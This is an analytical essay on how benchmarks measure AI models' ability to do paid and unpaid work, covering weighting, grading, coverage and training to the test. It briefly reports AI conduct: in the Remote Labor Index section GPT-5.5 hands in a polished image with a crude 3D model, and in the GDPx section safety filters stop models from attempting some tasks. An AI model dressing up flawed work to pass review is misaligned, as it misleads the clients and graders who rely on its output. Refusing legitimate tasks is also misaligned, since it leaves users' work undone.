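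### Where the tests depart from work

All three benchmarks come with fairly complete instructions. OpenAI tested how much this helps by cutting GDPval requests to 42% of their length on average. The shorter versions left out where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. This is direct evidence that a GDPval score overstates how well a model would handle the same work if given a vague request.

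Like GDPval, the other two benchmarks give the model no chance to revise its work after a client comments, so none of the three scores reflects how well a model revises.

The model also works without colleagues or a company. Brand and Burnham note that workers may have to keep in mind their employer's policies, processes and strategy, which the tasks leave out. The irrelevant files in APEX-Agents reproduce some of the clutter of an office, but Brand and Burnham can't say how realistic it is. The lack of company context matters less for the Remote Labor Index, because freelancers often know little about a client's business.

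Graders may reward appearance. Brand and Burnham found little information on how the benchmarks' organizers get experts to judge like a paying customer, except that Remote Labor Index evaluators are told to think as a reasonable client would. Claude Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 in the original GDPval results, with Claude doing particularly well on formatting and layout and GPT-5 on accuracy. OpenAI then prompted GPT-5 to check its work, with most of the detail in the prompt about layout, and its win rate rose by 5 points. This doesn't show that the graders were wrong, because appearance matters to real clients too. But a grader has less reason to notice a wrong figure in a tidy spreadsheet than someone who has to rely on it.

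Some of the software was unsuitable, which may have made models look worse than they were. Agents doing Remote Labor Index projects on a Linux desktop could not use Photoshop or Fusion 360, a design program, and had to use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable. Agents working from the command line relied on a separate video generator that often garbled text. In APEX-Agents, many of the 79 tools wrap well-known Python programs that models could probably use better without the wrapper.

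Web access makes a few GDPval tasks easier. About 5% of the tasks are written as if from a past date. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can look up what happened.

Complete instructions and hindsight raise scores on these benchmarks, while poor software and deliberately difficult tasks lower them. A score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what the model could do at work.

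### What a high score would mean for the professional

Because of these limits, Brand and Burnham expect high scores to lead to more delegation and checking, not the automation of whole jobs. They compare the likely effect to how coding agents have changed software engineering.

The cost analysis by Patwardhan and colleagues shows how much the checking matters. They consider an expert who asks the model for a deliverable, reviews it, and does the task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

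M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its output, w the model's win rate and H the time the expert needs without AI. On the public tasks H averaged 404 minutes and R 109 minutes. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate in this analysis was 39%. The expected time is then about 4.5 + 109 + 246, or 360 minutes. An expert using GPT-5 would be only 1.12 times as fast as one working alone.

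With 74% in the same formula and the other figures unchanged, the result is about 218 minutes, which makes the expert a little under twice as fast. Even if the model's work were always good enough, the expert would be only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing it would still take 109 minutes. The formula is pessimistic in some ways, since experts may get quicker at reviewing and can often fix a flawed deliverable without starting again. But it ignores the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

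### Brief requests and strict rubrics in DAYJOB

*DAYJOB*, by Stephanie Finley and colleagues at the data company Surge AI, is partly a response to the detailed requests in GDPval. Its 130 tasks combine short requests with many files. Healthcare tasks average 49 words per request and 20 input files, and finance tasks average 81 words and 26 files, compared with 1.2 files in GDPval's public set. The agent has to work out what the person needs, which files matter and whether the request rests on a mistake.

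In one finance task, a colleague is about to send a new client the first reports on its investment fund and asks whether there is any reason not to. One of the 13 files in the folder is a screenshot of a share price in South African cents, but someone has entered the number in the accounts as rand, which are worth 100 times as much, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors and recommended delaying the reports, but it missed this one and said it had found no other reason for delay. A GDPval-style request with an instruction to check the currency units would have removed the hardest part of the task.

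Each task has a rubric of specific requirements, with a median of 47.5 requirements per task in healthcare and 57.5 in finance. An attempt passes only if it meets every requirement. When the leaderboard opened in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results, passing 24.7% of healthcare attempts and 23.9% of finance attempts. The median model setup passed 0.6% in healthcare and 2.5% in finance.

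The all-or-nothing rule accounts for much of the difficulty. A model with an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 50 requirements would meet all 50 only about 22% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, but the results show a similar effect. When *DAYJOB* counts any attempt that meets at least 90% of the requirements as a pass, Opus 5.5's pass rate is 62.4% in healthcare and 58.3% in finance.

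Neither threshold is obviously right. The strict rule probably fails some usable work, since a client might forgive a missing minor detail. But because every requirement counts equally, a looser rule would pass some work with a decisive flaw. In the fund task, an agent could find the $25.7 million error, give the wrong advice about when to release the reports, and still meet 95% of the requirements.

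DAYJOB includes some of what GDPval leaves out, but the agent still works alone. It has no web access and is instructed not to ask for clarification, even from the colleague who sent the request.

Claude Opus 4.8 does the grading, and the paper reports no comparison of its verdicts with human graders' verdicts. OpenAI found that its GPT-5-based automated grader for GDPval agreed less with experts when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. The same could happen when one Claude model grades another. But the DAYJOB judge must open the files and cite evidence for each verdict, which leaves less room for favoritism than asking for an overall preference would.

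### Reporting what a score covers

Hua and colleagues propose that every work benchmark publish a short record with four fields, so that readers can see which part of the work a score covers:

- *Represented activity*: the kind of work the task stands for, such as analysis, design or record-keeping. The paper derives 18 such activities from O\*NET. Each is broader than a single task but narrower than an occupation.
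- *Tested setting*: the materials and tools the model gets, the role it plays, and the point in the workflow where it starts.
- *Required work product*: what the model must leave for the next person or system to use.
- *Evaluated result*: the part of that product that the graders or tests check.

The most useful step is to compare the last two fields. If the task or the benchmark's own claims require something that the grading doesn't check, Hua and colleagues call the omission an evaluation gap, and the builders should add a check or claim less. If only the wider workflow requires it, they call the omission a scope boundary. The score is then still valid for what the benchmark claims, but it doesn't support claims about the whole workflow.

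They apply this to a GDPval task in which the model, acting as a federal grant manager, designs a tool for assessing the risk of applicants. They classify the activity as design. The model gets no reference documents, only the name of a federal regulation it has to follow. Experts compare its tool with a professional's, and there is also a public 54-point rubric. The tool is supposed to work for every type of applicant, but the rubric does not check this, so a score from the rubric alone has an evaluation gap. In a real agency, someone would also have to approve and archive the tool. These steps are a scope boundary because the task does not include them.

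The medical equipment quotation has similar limits. If a grader failed to check each item's price against the spreadsheet, that would be an evaluation gap. The task doesn't include checking whether the manufacturer has the equipment in stock, so a good score is no evidence that the model would check this.

Filling in the record takes some judgment. Hua and colleagues had a second author code three cases independently, and the two sets of answers matched fully on 7 of 12 fields and partly on the other 5. After they clarified the definitions, a third author matched the published answers fully on 10 of 12. The scheme works better for rubrics and automatic tests, which list what they check, than for an expert's overall preference.

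### How Remote Labor Index scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3%

Such a record should include the tested setting. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the best published score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year, but the software, time and money available to the agents have also changed.

| Date | Best model or agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
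| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first scores probably understated what models could do. Brand and Burnham report that agents running in the organizers' own software had one hour per project and few of the relevant programs installed. The 2.5% score came from Manus, a commercial agent with its own software, so the one-hour limit may not explain it. The organizers then extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, which suggests that better conditions alone did not help much at that point.

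By July 2026 the setup was far more generous. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with the company Scale AI, gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent reviewed each deliverable as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The spending limit was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because it cost more to run. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. All three worked under the same conditions except for Fable 5's larger budget, so its lead mostly reflects differences between the models. The rise from 4.2% reflects changes in both the models and the setup, and the Center for AI Safety did not publish a test that separates the two effects.

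Fable 5's first published score was slightly different. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, it was 16.1% and covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the evaluation. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%.

The choice of grader could have changed these results more than the missing projects did. The Center built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. It tuned the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, then tried it on the newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human graders, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom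 and submitted it with a crude, misshapen 3D model, which a grader would notice only by opening the 3D file.

The November score comes from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its table lists 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Opus 5.5, 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9% for Fable 5.1. These percentages fit 99, 51, 50 and 43 successes out of 240, so Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra are one project apart, while Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance. If all four models had the same working conditions and graders, most of the increase from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 must come from the newer model. The table does not give the time limit, budget or graders for any of them. It shows that Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort, below its top setting, while the other models ran at their highest settings.

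## Which work is counted and how it is weighted

The Remote Labor Index leans towards design and media, APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and law, and GDPval spreads its tasks over 44 occupations. People pay for all of this work, so all three benchmarks arguably test something economically useful. But people pay for thousands of kinds of work, so a team that wants its benchmark to be economically useful still has to decide which kinds to include and how much each should count.

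If a team weights each job by the number of people who do it, the score describes how well a model handles the work of a typical worker. Weighting by wage bill (an occupation's employment multiplied by its average pay) reflects what employers spend on labour, so an hour of a surgeon's time counts for more than an hour of a care worker's. Weighting by a sector's output includes profits and rents as well as wages, so real estate counts heavily although it employs relatively few people. A team could also weight work by the revenue it expects AI to earn from that work.

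Each of these defines a different construct, and a benchmark may represent one well and the others badly. GDPval mixes two, because OpenAI started from the nine sectors that contribute most to GDP and then, according to Epoch AI, chose the highest-earning, mostly digital occupations in each.

### How the weights can decide which model wins

Suppose an economy has 20 software developers who earn $160,000 each and 80 administrators who earn $40,000 each. Model A scores 80 on software tasks and 40 on administrative tasks, while model B scores 60 on both. If w is the weight on software, a model's overall score is

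w × (software score) + (1 − w) × (administration score)

Software gets a weight of 0.2 if work is weighted by employment. It gets 0.5 if work is weighted by wages, because employers pay each of the two groups $3.2 million in total. It gets 0.8 if work is weighted by the revenue AI companies expect to earn from it and they expect 80% of that revenue to come from software.

| Weighting | Software | Administration | Model A | Model B |
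|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.2 | 0.8 | 48 | 60 |
| Wages | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60 | 60 |
| Expected AI revenue | 0.8 | 0.2 | 72 | 60 |

Depending on the weights, B wins by 12 points, the two models tie, or A wins by 12 points, although neither model has changed. A team that reports a plain average is also choosing weights, perhaps without meaning to. If its benchmark has 80 software tasks and 20 administrative ones, software gets a weight of 0.8.

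The order flips only because the two models have different strengths. If A did better than B at both kinds of work, no set of weights could put B ahead. A field where every model gets the same score doesn't affect the ranking either, however heavily it is weighted. So how much the choice of weights matters in practice depends on how much the strengths of real models differ.

### Where agent benchmarks concentrate

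*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of benchmark tasks with the labour market. The researchers collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total. These included GDPval, the public part of the Remote Labor Index and several sets of programming problems. To save money, they classified only 10,288 of the tasks, sampling the larger benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added little variety.

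GPT-5 then matched each task to O\*NET by domain (one of 23 job families, such as legal work or management) and by skill, such as getting information or working with computers. Wang and colleagues compared the resulting counts with US employment, and separately with employment multiplied by median salary. Another model labelled the tasks in each occupation as digital or physical.

Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks, mostly through programming tasks, although this job family accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, even though the paper estimates that 88% of management work is digital. Legal work, which is 70% digital, made up 0.3%, and architecture and engineering, which is 71% digital, made up 0.7%. These small shares can't be due to physical work that a language model can't do.

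Benchmarks also concentrated on the skills of getting information and working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by how important the skill is to it. Few benchmark tasks involved interacting with other people, although most jobs require it.

A large benchmark can still be narrow. WebShop, a simulated shopping site, has 12,251 tasks but covers only two of the 23 job families (8.7%). GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 11 (47.8%), and no other benchmark in the study covers more. A family counts as covered if even one task falls in it, so these figures measure breadth, not whether the tasks are in the right proportions.

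Two people checked how GPT-5 classified a random sample of 90 tasks. Agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. That is high enough to trust the finding about computing, which is large, but the smallest shares are less reliable. Legal work's 0.3% could come entirely from GPT-5 misclassifying about one in 300 of the other examples, so the figure is best read as "very little".

Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience. Researchers favour fields where they can write clear instructions and check results automatically, as they can in programming. It may take a year, by contrast, to find out whether a manager was right to delay a product. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that software can do tasks in many other fields, so a model that codes well may be useful to an accountant who doesn't program. Employment figures for computing therefore understate the value of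 coding skill, but a coding test doesn't measure whether the model knows which costs the accountant may deduct.

This weakens the claim that an average of the available agent benchmarks measures AI's ability to do human work. A programming benchmark can still be valid for claims about programming.

### Mercor's map of the economy

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about coverage with fewer, more selectively chosen benchmarks. It maps 29 benchmarks to O\*NET's 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. Mercor chose benchmarks that test agents on realistic work and that top models have not saturated (scored so high that the benchmark no longer separates them). A language model matched the prompts to O\*NET tasks, and a task counted as covered if it received at least five prompts.

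By this standard, the 29 benchmarks cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, and at least one task in each of 208 occupations. Coverage varies widely by occupational family. Some coverage exists for 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, compared with 21 of 51 in office and administrative work and 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Six of the 22 families have no coverage. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

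Mercor has a commercial reason to find gaps. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), Mercor's chief executive announces a $750 million funding round and describes the company's business as supplying AI developers and other companies with expert data for training and evaluating models. Such a company could turn an uncovered occupation into a product, and the map includes a stated hope of helping to fill the gaps.

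That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and Mercor is open about what lowers them. An incomplete list of benchmarks must understate coverage. Capping the number of benchmarks per job family lowers the figure, especially for software, and excluding saturated benchmarks omits work that models already do well. Mercor also counts private prompts from its own APEX benchmarks, but requires other companies' benchmarks to have at least 25 public tasks. The 90% figure also includes physical work, such as bricklaying, which a test of office agents shouldn't be expected to cover.

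The standard for covering an occupation, however, is lenient. O\*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, from drafting contracts to presenting evidence in court, but five prompts about contracts would be enough to count lawyers as covered.

Mercor and Wang and colleagues seem to disagree about why benchmarks cover the work they do. Mercor finds that a task is more likely to be covered if its occupation has a large wage bill, after controlling for the task's exposure to AI. Its benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks heavily but barely touch those of legal secretaries and court clerks, whose work is similarly exposed. Mercor infers that the field is targeting the largest labour markets first. Wang and colleagues find no such focus on economic value, and their main example of valuable work that benchmarks neglect is management.

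The two results are compatible because Mercor picked benchmarks for economic relevance and limited how many were about software, whereas Wang and colleagues took a broad range of agent benchmarks. Builders who want to test valuable work may well start with the best-paid occupations, even if most builders start with whatever is easy to grade. Both approaches leave out smaller middle-income office occupations, and weighting a benchmark by wages would do little to correct that.

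Both maps also miss tasks that O\*NET leaves out. Nordqvist (2026), in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, reports that TaskNet, a Stanford project, interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in O\*NET. A benchmark could cover every listed task in those occupations and still miss some of the work people do in them.

### Testing knowledge of jobs away from a desk

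*ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026) covers occupations that agent benchmarks leave out by asking questions about the work. A language model can't bend sheet metal, for example, but it can answer questions about how to do it safely. The benchmark has 480 multiple-choice questions on 116 occupations, with at least one occupation from each of the 21 major groups in the federal classification.

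For each occupation, the team listed trusted publishers such as regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. Software pulled short passages from these publishers' documents and turned each into a question with six options, one of which is supported by the passage. For example, one passage gives the workplace limit for certain anaesthetic gases as 2 parts per million over at most an hour. The question written from it was what a vet should do about the concentration during surgery on a large animal, and leading models disagreed on the answer.

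Of the 15 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 62.4%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 60.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 58.7%. All are now several generations old. The leading models scored about 78% to 80% on questions for healthcare practitioners but only 36% to 43% on those for office and administrative workers, so a model's overall score depends heavily on the mix of occupations.

When Krishnan and colleagues weighted occupations by wage bill, the top three models' scores rose to 66.8%, 64.2% and 63.4%, but their order did not change. This is evidence against reading too much into the example of models A and B, since real models may have similar strengths and weaknesses. But it is a weak test, because the team had already divided its questions among the major occupational groups roughly in proportion to their wage bills, so this weighting changed less than weighting by employment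 would have.

The most striking results are also the least reliable. GPT-5.4 answered nothing correctly for actuaries, sheet metal workers, or fish and game wardens, and scored 11% for flight attendants. With about four questions per occupation on average, a zero may reflect only three or four facts that the model didn't know. The 11% could be one correct answer in nine attempts, if three questions were asked three times each. One flight attendant question is about boarding pay in a single airline's union agreement, which a good flight attendant at another airline wouldn't know either.

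Many of the failures disappeared when models could search the web, and the leading models reached 78% to 80% on the multiple-choice version. Without search, the test mostly measures recall of rules and numbers, which is a part of professional knowledge but a smaller part of doing a job. Krishnan and colleagues accept this, describing a correct answer as agreement with an authoritative source, not as a sign that the model would make the right decision at work.

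Still, the scores line up closely with GDPval's. The rank correlation was 0.90 across the five models tested on both, and 0.92 with the GDPval-AA ratings across eleven models. Five models is a very small sample, and the eleven include both weak and strong ones, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The result suggests that a test can depart somewhat from paid deliverables, here by asking questions about rules, and still rank models in a similar order, but it can't show that the models are useful to a sheet metal worker.

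### The case for following the money

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, rejected the aim of representing the whole economy when it launched its own benchmark in November 2026. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it "a mistake" to build a general-purpose benchmark from shares of GDP or O\*NET occupations. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where a very capable model earns back its cost many times over, and they think anyone tracking the best models should test them there.

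GDPx covers 11 domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment, and recursive self-improvement (AI research that makes AI better). It deliberately leaves out government, real estate, and insurance. The benchmark's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*, lists 206 tasks from 14 specialist data companies. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 12.0%.

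*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a follow-up (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), argues that Claude Fable 5.2 already costs more than many tasks can justify, and that the gap will widen as the strongest models become more expensive. If a firm would never use the best model for routine data entry, it has no use for that model's score on data entry.

This argument is convincing for someone deciding which top model to buy for chip design, because a benchmark made up mostly of tasks that cheap models do well will distinguish poorly between expensive ones. However, part of a benchmark's ability to distinguish between top models comes from the difficulty of its tasks rather than its choice of domains. Government and insurance also have hard problems, and a team could write tasks about them that today's models fail.

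GDPx and GDPval arguably serve different purposes, so neither choice of domains is a mistake in general. A labour ministry that wants to know which workers AI might affect needs the occupations that GDPx leaves out, whether or not AI companies ever earn much from them. Revenue is also a poor guide to benefit. If a model saves millions of clerks half an hour a day, competition may keep its price so low that the developer earns little, while the clerks and their employers gain a lot. Weighting by revenue would give that work very little weight despite the benefit.

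The revenue that Kan and colleagues have in mind is a forecast, which also creates a risk of circularity. If AI turns out to earn a great deal in insurance, a benchmark with no insurance tasks won't have shown that in advance. GDP shares are a cruder guide to where AI will earn money, but they don't depend on a forecast about AI, and tasks chosen by GDP share could show that such a forecast is wrong.

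The GDPx results also show that the choice of weights matters when comparing real models. At launch, Opus 5.5 led overall and in three domains, including chip design. Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 10.9% and led in biology and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra came third with 9.6% and led in materials science and recursive self-improvement. A buyer who cared only about software would therefore have picked Gemini 4 Carbon over Opus 5.5. However, GDPx has only 206 tasks across 11 domains, an average of fewer than 20 per domain, so some of the domain leads could be luck.

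By the end of November, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%. But Kan and colleagues call Astra "bad" at software engineering, so its lead depends on how much weight the other ten domains get.

Finance and law were among the chosen domains but had almost no influence on the first ranking, because nearly every model scored zero on them. For its November update, SemiAnalysis published a second leaderboard that gives partial credit in these two domains, so they can affect the order.

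That second leaderboard also drops cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety filters sometimes stop a model from attempting a task. Kan and colleagues say one can defend either version as the correct one. A measure of commercial usefulness should count refusals because they leave a company's work undone, but a measure of ability should not, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done the task. Scores from the same 206 tasks can therefore measure either usefulness or ability, depending on how refusals are treated.

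### What people do without pay

Weighting tasks by employment, wages, output or revenue leaves out unpaid work. A nurse's explanation of a diagnosis to a patient counts because nursing is a paid occupation, but when the patient's daughter goes through the same diagnosis with him, her work gets no weight, even though she may need a model's help more than the nurse does. A volunteer treasurer's accounts and a tenant's letter to a landlord are left out too.

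Most consumer requests to ChatGPT are not for work. In OpenAI's data, work fell from 51.6% of these requests to 32.2% (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%, while help with coding has fallen to 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). Programming makes up a far larger share of agent benchmarks than of consumer requests.

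Claude's users lean more towards work. 新智元's *Anthropic最新报告摸透全球打工人* (2026), an account of Anthropic's June 2026 usage report, puts personal use at about 35% of conversations on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends.

The ChatGPT figures cover consumer use, so they understate work done through company accounts and specialised coding tools. The share of work requests can also fall without people using ChatGPT less for work, if private use grows faster. And counting requests gives a request for a synonym the same weight as one for a business plan.

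Even so, the private two thirds is hard to call economically useless. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, an earlier study of ChatGPT use released in September 2025, counted personal benefit as economic value alongside productivity at work. Economists have long accepted that people can gain from things they get free. On that broader definition, a test of whether a model gives sound advice about sleep measures something economically useful, even though the advice is not a professional deliverable and GDPval would not include it.

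A benchmark team could weight tasks by use instead of by pay. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026) makes this easier for work-related tasks, with data on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries. But people tend to stop asking for things that a model does badly, so weighting by use would favour what models can already do. It would also let a thousand recipe requests outweigh one question about a drug interaction, even though a wrong answer to that question could do the most harm.

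Public goods cause a different problem, because neither pay nor personal use reflects their value. If a model helped a health department spot an outbreak a week earlier, most of the benefit would go to people who never paid for the model or used it. Epidemiology is a small occupation with a small wage bill, so that ability would count for almost nothing in a benchmark weighted by wages. Early warning of an epidemic has no market price, so a team that wants to count this ability has to choose the weight itself.

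## How a prompt with no use at work can track progress

All these ways of weighting work assume that a benchmark's tasks should represent things people want done. Defenders of non-work prompts disagree. They think a task can be informative because of the abilities it requires, even if nobody wants the result.

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), for example, tests whether a model can find the single best move in each of 100 chess positions. Epoch concedes that "the broader significance of chess is low" but thinks the puzzles plausibly measure planning and spatial reasoning, which matter in other tasks too. A program created the positions by simulating games, so they could not have appeared in older training data. A chess engine supplied the answers, so Epoch avoids the hour or more that a GDPval grader needs for one comparison.

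In general, a task can track progress if it draws on abilities that useful tasks also need, if models are unlikely to have practised it, and if testers can easily judge the result. For example, suppose puzzle scores correlate at 0.8 with an underlying ability, and scores on a work task correlate at 0.7 with the same ability. If the two tasks have nothing else in common, the expected correlation between their scores is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, whether or not the puzzle itself is useful.

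Training models on the puzzle can make it a worse measure of the ability without changing its usefulness at work. Suppose some developers do this, and it doubles the variance of the scores, with all the added variance unrelated to the ability. The puzzle's correlation with the ability falls from 0.8 to 0.8/√2, or about 0.57, and its expected correlation with the work task falls to about 0.40.

The calculation assumes that a shared ability exists and that the puzzle draws on it, and someone has to check these assumptions for each prompt.

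### The pelican test

Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, tests new models with the request "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG file describes an image in code, listing the position, size and colour of each shape for a web browser to draw. A wheel can be one line that gives a circle's centre and radius. A language model can therefore draw by writing text, but it has to work out where the pedals are and put the pelican's feet there, usually without seeing the picture.

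Writing code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle plausibly requires abilities that matter elsewhere, such as writing correct code and keeping many positions consistent. The task was also hard enough to separate models for a long time. In November 2025, Willison wrote in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* that even the best models' pelicans looked "laughably awful" and that few models could get the shape of a bicycle right.

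Willison meant the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare models, but the quality of the drawings turned out to match his sense of how useful the models were. The first pelicans, from October 2024, were junk, and later models mostly drew better ones. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro was drawing pelicans that someone could use as illustrations.

On 16 April 2026, Alibaba released Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. In a blog post that day, Willison (2026) compared drawings by Opus and a compressed, 21-gigabyte version of the Qwen model running on a laptop. The Qwen model drew a bicycle frame of the correct shape. Opus got the frame wrong twice, in different ways, the second time at its maximum thinking level. Willison very much doubted that the small model was more powerful or useful than Opus, and concluded that the test's results no longer tracked usefulness, even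 loosely.

One reversal is compatible with a fairly strong correlation. If drawing scores and usefulness both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.56, as in the example above, the model that draws better will be the less useful one in about 31% of randomly chosen pairs. At a correlation of 0.9, this will still happen in about 14% of pairs. A buyer choosing between two models should therefore not rely on the pelican drawings, but they could still show roughly how far models have come in two years.

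However, the evidence for the correlation was weak from the start. It rests on one person's impressions of both the drawings and the models, during a period when nearly everything about AI models was improving. Any two things that improve over time will correlate, whether or not they depend on the same ability. A stricter test is whether the drawings correctly rank models released at about the same time, and they did not for the two models released on 16 April.

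### Were developers training for pelicans?

A surprisingly good pelican may be the result of training to the test, since the pelican is now famous enough to give AI companies a motive. Willison's main reply in 2025 was that a company that did this would get caught, because anyone who saw an excellent pelican would ask for other animals on other vehicles. Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI denied that the company was optimising for SVG art.

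The April result gave Willison "a little glint of suspicion", so he tried one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. Qwen won again, partly because it gave the flamingo sunglasses and labelled them in the code. The second win is evidence against the idea that Alibaba had trained the model on pelicans and bicycles alone.

Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran a much more systematic version of this check in July. He combined eight animals with six vehicles to make 48 prompts, including the pelican on a bicycle. Seven models from different companies each drew every prompt three times, producing 1,008 images. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the scene from 1 to 5, and Castillo averaged the three ratings.

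Pelicans on bicycles came 42nd of the 48 combinations. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, and bicycles fifth of the six vehicles. This doesn't rule out training, because bicycles are hard to draw. The judge found a missing or disconnected part in about two thirds of them. Castillo therefore used a regression to adjust for difficulty. In simplified form, it treats each score as

L + C + P + B + X + noise

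where L is how well the company's model draws in general, C is how easy the combination is for the average model, P is the company's extra success with pelicans, B its extra success with bicycles, and X anything further for a pelican on a bicycle. A company that had trained for the test should have a high P, B or X.

None clearly did. The pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points. GLM-5.2 had the largest effect for the exact combination, +0.35 points, which was within the range of chance. Only one of the 21 effects was statistically significant at the 5% level, a bicycle effect of +0.27 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 21 tests.

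Castillo also looked for signs that models had memorised a particular picture. All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, which was true of no other combination. He did not find this strange, because 81% of all the bicycle images and 78% of all the pelican images also faced right.

The result is reassuring about blatant cheating. Willison (2026), who called the pelican benchmark "deeply unscientific", praised the work as far more diligent than his own spot checks. But the confidence intervals averaged about ±0.6 points on a scale spanning only four points, so the experiment could have missed a half-point gain from training. The regression also compares each company with the average of the seven. If all seven had trained on pelicans to the same extent, the gain would have been included in C, and the combination would simply have looked easier. Pelicans' low raw ranking is only weak evidence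 against this, because nobody knows how they would have ranked without training.

Castillo also points out that if a company trained its model on SVG drawing in general, its results on all 48 combinations would improve together, and the model would look the same as one that was simply good. He says Google DeepMind openly optimises for SVG and others may do so quietly. Such training could also explain why the small Qwen model won with both the pelican and the flamingo, although there is no direct evidence that it does.

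By Cronbach and Meehl's rule about coaching, the pelican test remains valid after general SVG practice if the practice improves other work along with the drawings. Hu, Huo and colleagues report a similar transfer in *Lmgame Bench*, where training models on the puzzle games Sokoban and Tetris improved their performance on diverse other tasks. If SVG practice improves only SVG drawing, a good pelican is little evidence of a model's usefulness to anyone who doesn't need drawings.

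Companies can also train for work benchmarks, as OpenAI's extra training on GDPval showed. Training on professional tasks at least gives customers a model that is better at those tasks, whereas training on pelican drawings may improve only the drawings. But that benefit gives companies a commercial reason to train on paid work even when no benchmark exists, which makes paid work a worse test of some constructs.

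### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed one such construct in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills rather than the amount of skill already acquired. If one person learns to prepare tax returns in a week and another takes five years to reach the same standard, the first learned far more efficiently, but a test of tax returns alone would miss the difference. It would also miss the difference between a model that can pick up tax law from a short guide and one whose developer bought a vast collection of worked returns to train it on.

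Measuring this requires tasks that nobody has practised. Each of Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and basic geometry, so a failure can't be due to missing expertise. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, was solved by at least two members of the public.

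*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) argues that these puzzles tracked progress that mattered. Between 2019 and 2024, models improved on many benchmarks as developers made them larger, but they did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose only when OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. The same kind of reasoning later made coding agents commercially successful. If this account is right, scores on coloured-grid puzzles reflected an economically important change before most of its effects arrived. However, this is a single episode, and the Foundation is describing the success of its own test after the fact.

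The puzzles then became vulnerable to training. The Foundation describes how a developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of repetitions, even a new puzzle would be close to one the model had practised. Keeping the official test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if they resemble the public ones.

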